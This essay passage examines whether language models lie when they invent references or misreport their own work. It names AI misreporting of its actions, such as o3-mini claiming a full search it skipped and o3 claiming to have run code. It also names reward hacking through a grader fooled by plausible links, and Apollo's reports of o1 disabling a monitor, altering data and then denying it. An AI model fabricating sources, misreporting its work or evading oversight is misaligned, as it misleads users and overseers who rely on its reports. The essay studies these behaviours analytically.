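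In December 2024, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged 180 responses (0.17%) from the full version of o1, including 43 (0.04%) that were intentional hallucinations. In one example from the report, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for papers on the subject. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that "references must not be invented" and planned to tell the user that it couldn't find any. But its answer cited four works, the first of them a 2018 article by "Souza, D. A. & Santos, R. F." in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*. OpenAI searched briefly for this article and didn't find it.

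Here the model explicitly rejects in its chain of thought what it goes on to do in its answer. If we treat the chain of thought as a record of the model's intentions, it intended to admit ignorance and then departed from that plan, so the answer didn't carry out a plan to deceive the user, even though this case looks like better evidence of lying than the brownie links. If the chain of thought is not a reliable record, then the remark about plausible links is weaker evidence of intention too. OpenAI calls it an open question whether chains of thought accurately reflect how a model reaches its answer.

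OpenAI concluded that neither version had purposely deceived users for any reason other than satisfying their requests. Users of LessWrong disagreed about what this meant. One asked o1-preview whether people who request references want real links or merely plausible ones, and it answered that they generally expect valid ones. On this view, fake links can't be an attempt to satisfy the user, because the model can state that fake links wouldn't do so. Another user replied that a model can answer that question correctly and still not use the information when it writes a list of links.

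A user in the same discussion presented a possible cause. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader may have judged how good o1's answers looked without being able to open links or see the chain of thought. A fake link would then score as well as a real one, and training could reinforce reasoning aimed at producing plausible links. The proposal also assumes that the training examples contained invented links. If it is correct, similar behaviour should appear wherever a grader can't tell a good answer from one that looks good, such as in difficult mathematical proofs. The user asked o1 to prove a statement and then its opposite, and got a supposed proof of each. This is only weak support, as the user acknowledged.

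A commenter objected that o1 might not have recognized the links as fake, since models can reproduce many real addresses without web access. "Plausible" can also mean "reasonable", and GPT-4o treated the Sally's Baking Addiction link as real when questioned about it. The original poster replied that the chain of thought contrasts plausible links with actual ones and also includes a statement that the model can't retrieve addresses.

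The objection is a good reason not to infer from o1's lack of web access that it knew each link was false, but it explains the result less well. If o1 had been recalling addresses from popular baking sites, we would expect at least one or two of the twelve to be real. Poor memory also doesn't explain why o1 would recommend plausible links in its chain of thought.

The grader proposal explains that, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to confirm it. The available test scores don't suggest that this training made the model less accurate overall. On SimpleQA, o1-preview's hallucination rate was 44%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, and on a test about birthdays the rates were 32% and 45%. But testers had told OpenAI informally that the o1 models hallucinated more, so the tests may not cover the cases where invention increased. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model,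 one with a grader that opens every link and one with a grader that can't open any, and compare their links and chains of thought.

If the proposal is correct, o1 produced fake links because such links had fooled a grader. This is deception in the biological sense, which doesn't require intention. Some orchids attract male bees by resembling females, and the resemblance exists because it fooled bees in the past, but an orchid has no intentions. A model could acquire the habit of inventing links in much the same way. In the o1 case, only the chain of thought suggests an intention to deceive.

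### False reports from o3-mini and o3

Models also make false statements about their own work. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini a short program that finds the factors of 6,340,427 by trying each possible divisor. They told it to follow the program exactly and then say whether it had skipped any steps. A comment in the program suggested that the number was prime, but it equals 1,861 × 3,407. In their main example, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning shows that it skipped steps, noticed this, and decided to tell the user the opposite. Without the comment, o3-mini still almost always called the number prime, but it was much less likely to claim that it had done the full search.

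When a model falsely reports that it didn't skip steps, that is better evidence of deception than an invented reference. The model may never have learned whether a study exists, but it had just written the text that shows the skipped steps and could still use it.

Halstead and Westover attribute the behaviour to how OpenAI trains these models to follow its written rules. A reward model scores only the final answer, not the chain of thought, so it can't detect a false claim about how the model reached the answer. To test this, they compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say hadn't gone through that stage of training. They used five versions of the prompt, with about 30 answers to each. Their table lists 61 lies and 60 admissions for o1-preview, and 123 lies and 3 admissions for o1. In the remaining cases, the model made neither kind of statement or didn't answer because of usage limits.

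The difference is large, but it may have other causes, since o1 and o1-preview could differ in more than this one stage. The lie rates in the post's text (6.7% and 27%) are also much lower than those in its table. When the prompt hinted that the number was prime, o1-preview lied less, whereas o3-mini lied more. Halstead and Westover also consider a more innocent explanation, that the model might treat the request as an invitation to pretend because it is so unreasonable to ask a chatbot to try up to about 2,500 divisors by hand.

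Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, reported similar statements in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool to do so. In one case it claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, o3 often defended them with more invented claims. Transluce suggested that this could be partly because the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had obtained a number, it would have no record of the process and would produce a plausible account.

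Some of o3's claims would make little sense as lies. One user reported that it claimed to have needed a weekend to read documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. This made the model seem slower, and nothing suggests that the user would have preferred a slower reader. But a human colleague could easily have written the same sentence. Much of a model's training text comes from people who read at weekends, so conditional frequency predicts claims like this even if the model has no intention to mislead.

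The o3-mini case is harder to explain this way, because the summary describes a decision to misreport. A model could also learn to make such statements by imitating people in pretraining, then make them more often because reinforcement learning rewards convincing reports.

### What would separate a guess from a lie

Suppose researchers ask a model for evidence that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. In half of the conversations, they tell it that software will check every reference, and in the other half, that the reader has no way to check. The model invents a study in 10 out of 100 conversations when told about the software and in 60 out of 100 when told the reader can't check. In separate conversations, it correctly identifies 55 of those 60 studies as fake.

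These hypothetical results would count against confabulation, because the model can recognize the fakes, and against a simple lack of knowledge, which would be the same in both conditions. But they wouldn't prove that the model lied. A model that was only guessing might also be more careful when a wrong answer is likely to be caught. And people who expect someone to check their references usually write accurate ones, so a base model could learn the same difference from its training text.

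A stronger case for deception would need evidence about what causes the model to invent the source. Researchers would first have to find an internal signal for "this source doesn't exist" and confirm that it stays low for real but obscure papers. They could then raise the signal. If the model had been guessing, it should now withhold the source. If it had been lying, it should still give the source as long as the reader would believe it, and stop when the source no longer helped to convince the reader. The result would have to hold across different wordings and claims.

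Methods for making models honest could also test whether a chatbot can tell invented sources from real ones. Anthropic evaluated such methods on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The most effective were fine-tuning on general anti-deception examples and prompts that encourage honesty. If these methods stopped a chatbot from inventing sources but not from citing real ones, we could infer that it had been able to tell them apart. If it withheld both equally, it probably couldn't. Neither result would show why it had invented sources.

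Tests by Apollo Research, an organization that checks AI systems for deception, suggest that o1 can deceive when a situation encourages it. Apollo gave o1 goals that conflicted with those of its developers, and in some cases it disabled what it took to be a monitoring system or secretly altered data. When the testers asked about this afterwards, it denied its actions or gave false explanations in 99% of cases, according to OpenAI's summary. The denials concerned what the model had just done and had an obvious use in the scenario. Neither is true of the brownie links, so Apollo's results make it more credible that o1 lied about references but don't show that it did.

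### Why a confession is weak evidence

Davis asked ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. It cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that had supposedly found 9% more citations for articles people tweeted about. Davis had studied the subject for years and didn't recognize the study. He searched for it for 20 minutes and contacted an editor at *Science*, who hadn't heard of it either. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologized for its mistake and replied that it couldn't find any such study. Davis thought this admission made the answer a lie, when it might otherwise have been mere bullshit.

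The apology doesn't support that conclusion. It came after a user asked for the source of a doubtful claim, and in ordinary writing people often respond to that question by withdrawing the claim. Several of Davis's readers made this point, and one described the apology as another generated pattern. ChatGPT's wording also implied that it had looked for the study, although that version couldn't search the web. When Davis asked how the mistake had happened, the reply attributed it to outdated training data, which doesn't explain a reference to a study that never existed.

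ChatGPT gave another reader several papers that didn't exist, but when he asked whether it had made them up, it denied ever doing so. The two replies followed the same kind of invention, so the apology is no better evidence that ChatGPT knew it was inventing a study than the denial is that it didn't. Both replies depended on the conversation so far, as any answer does, and not on a record of how the model had produced the earlier text.

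Confessions are useful only if they are more common after a model invents something than after it answers accurately. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results of five hallucination tests.

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
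| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The article doesn't account for the other 4.7% of cases. In the cases it does account for, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed falsely after about 21% of the answers that contained none.

These confessions are good evidence that an answer is wrong, much better than an apology from a model without such training, but they are weak evidence about intention. OpenAI trained the model to confess after the fact, so it may have learned to detect errors in a finished answer that it missed while writing. According to the article, a model also won't confess to behaviour that it doesn't know is wrong. A model may therefore confess after either a lie or a guess, and it may fail to confess because it made an honest mistake or is maintaining a lie.
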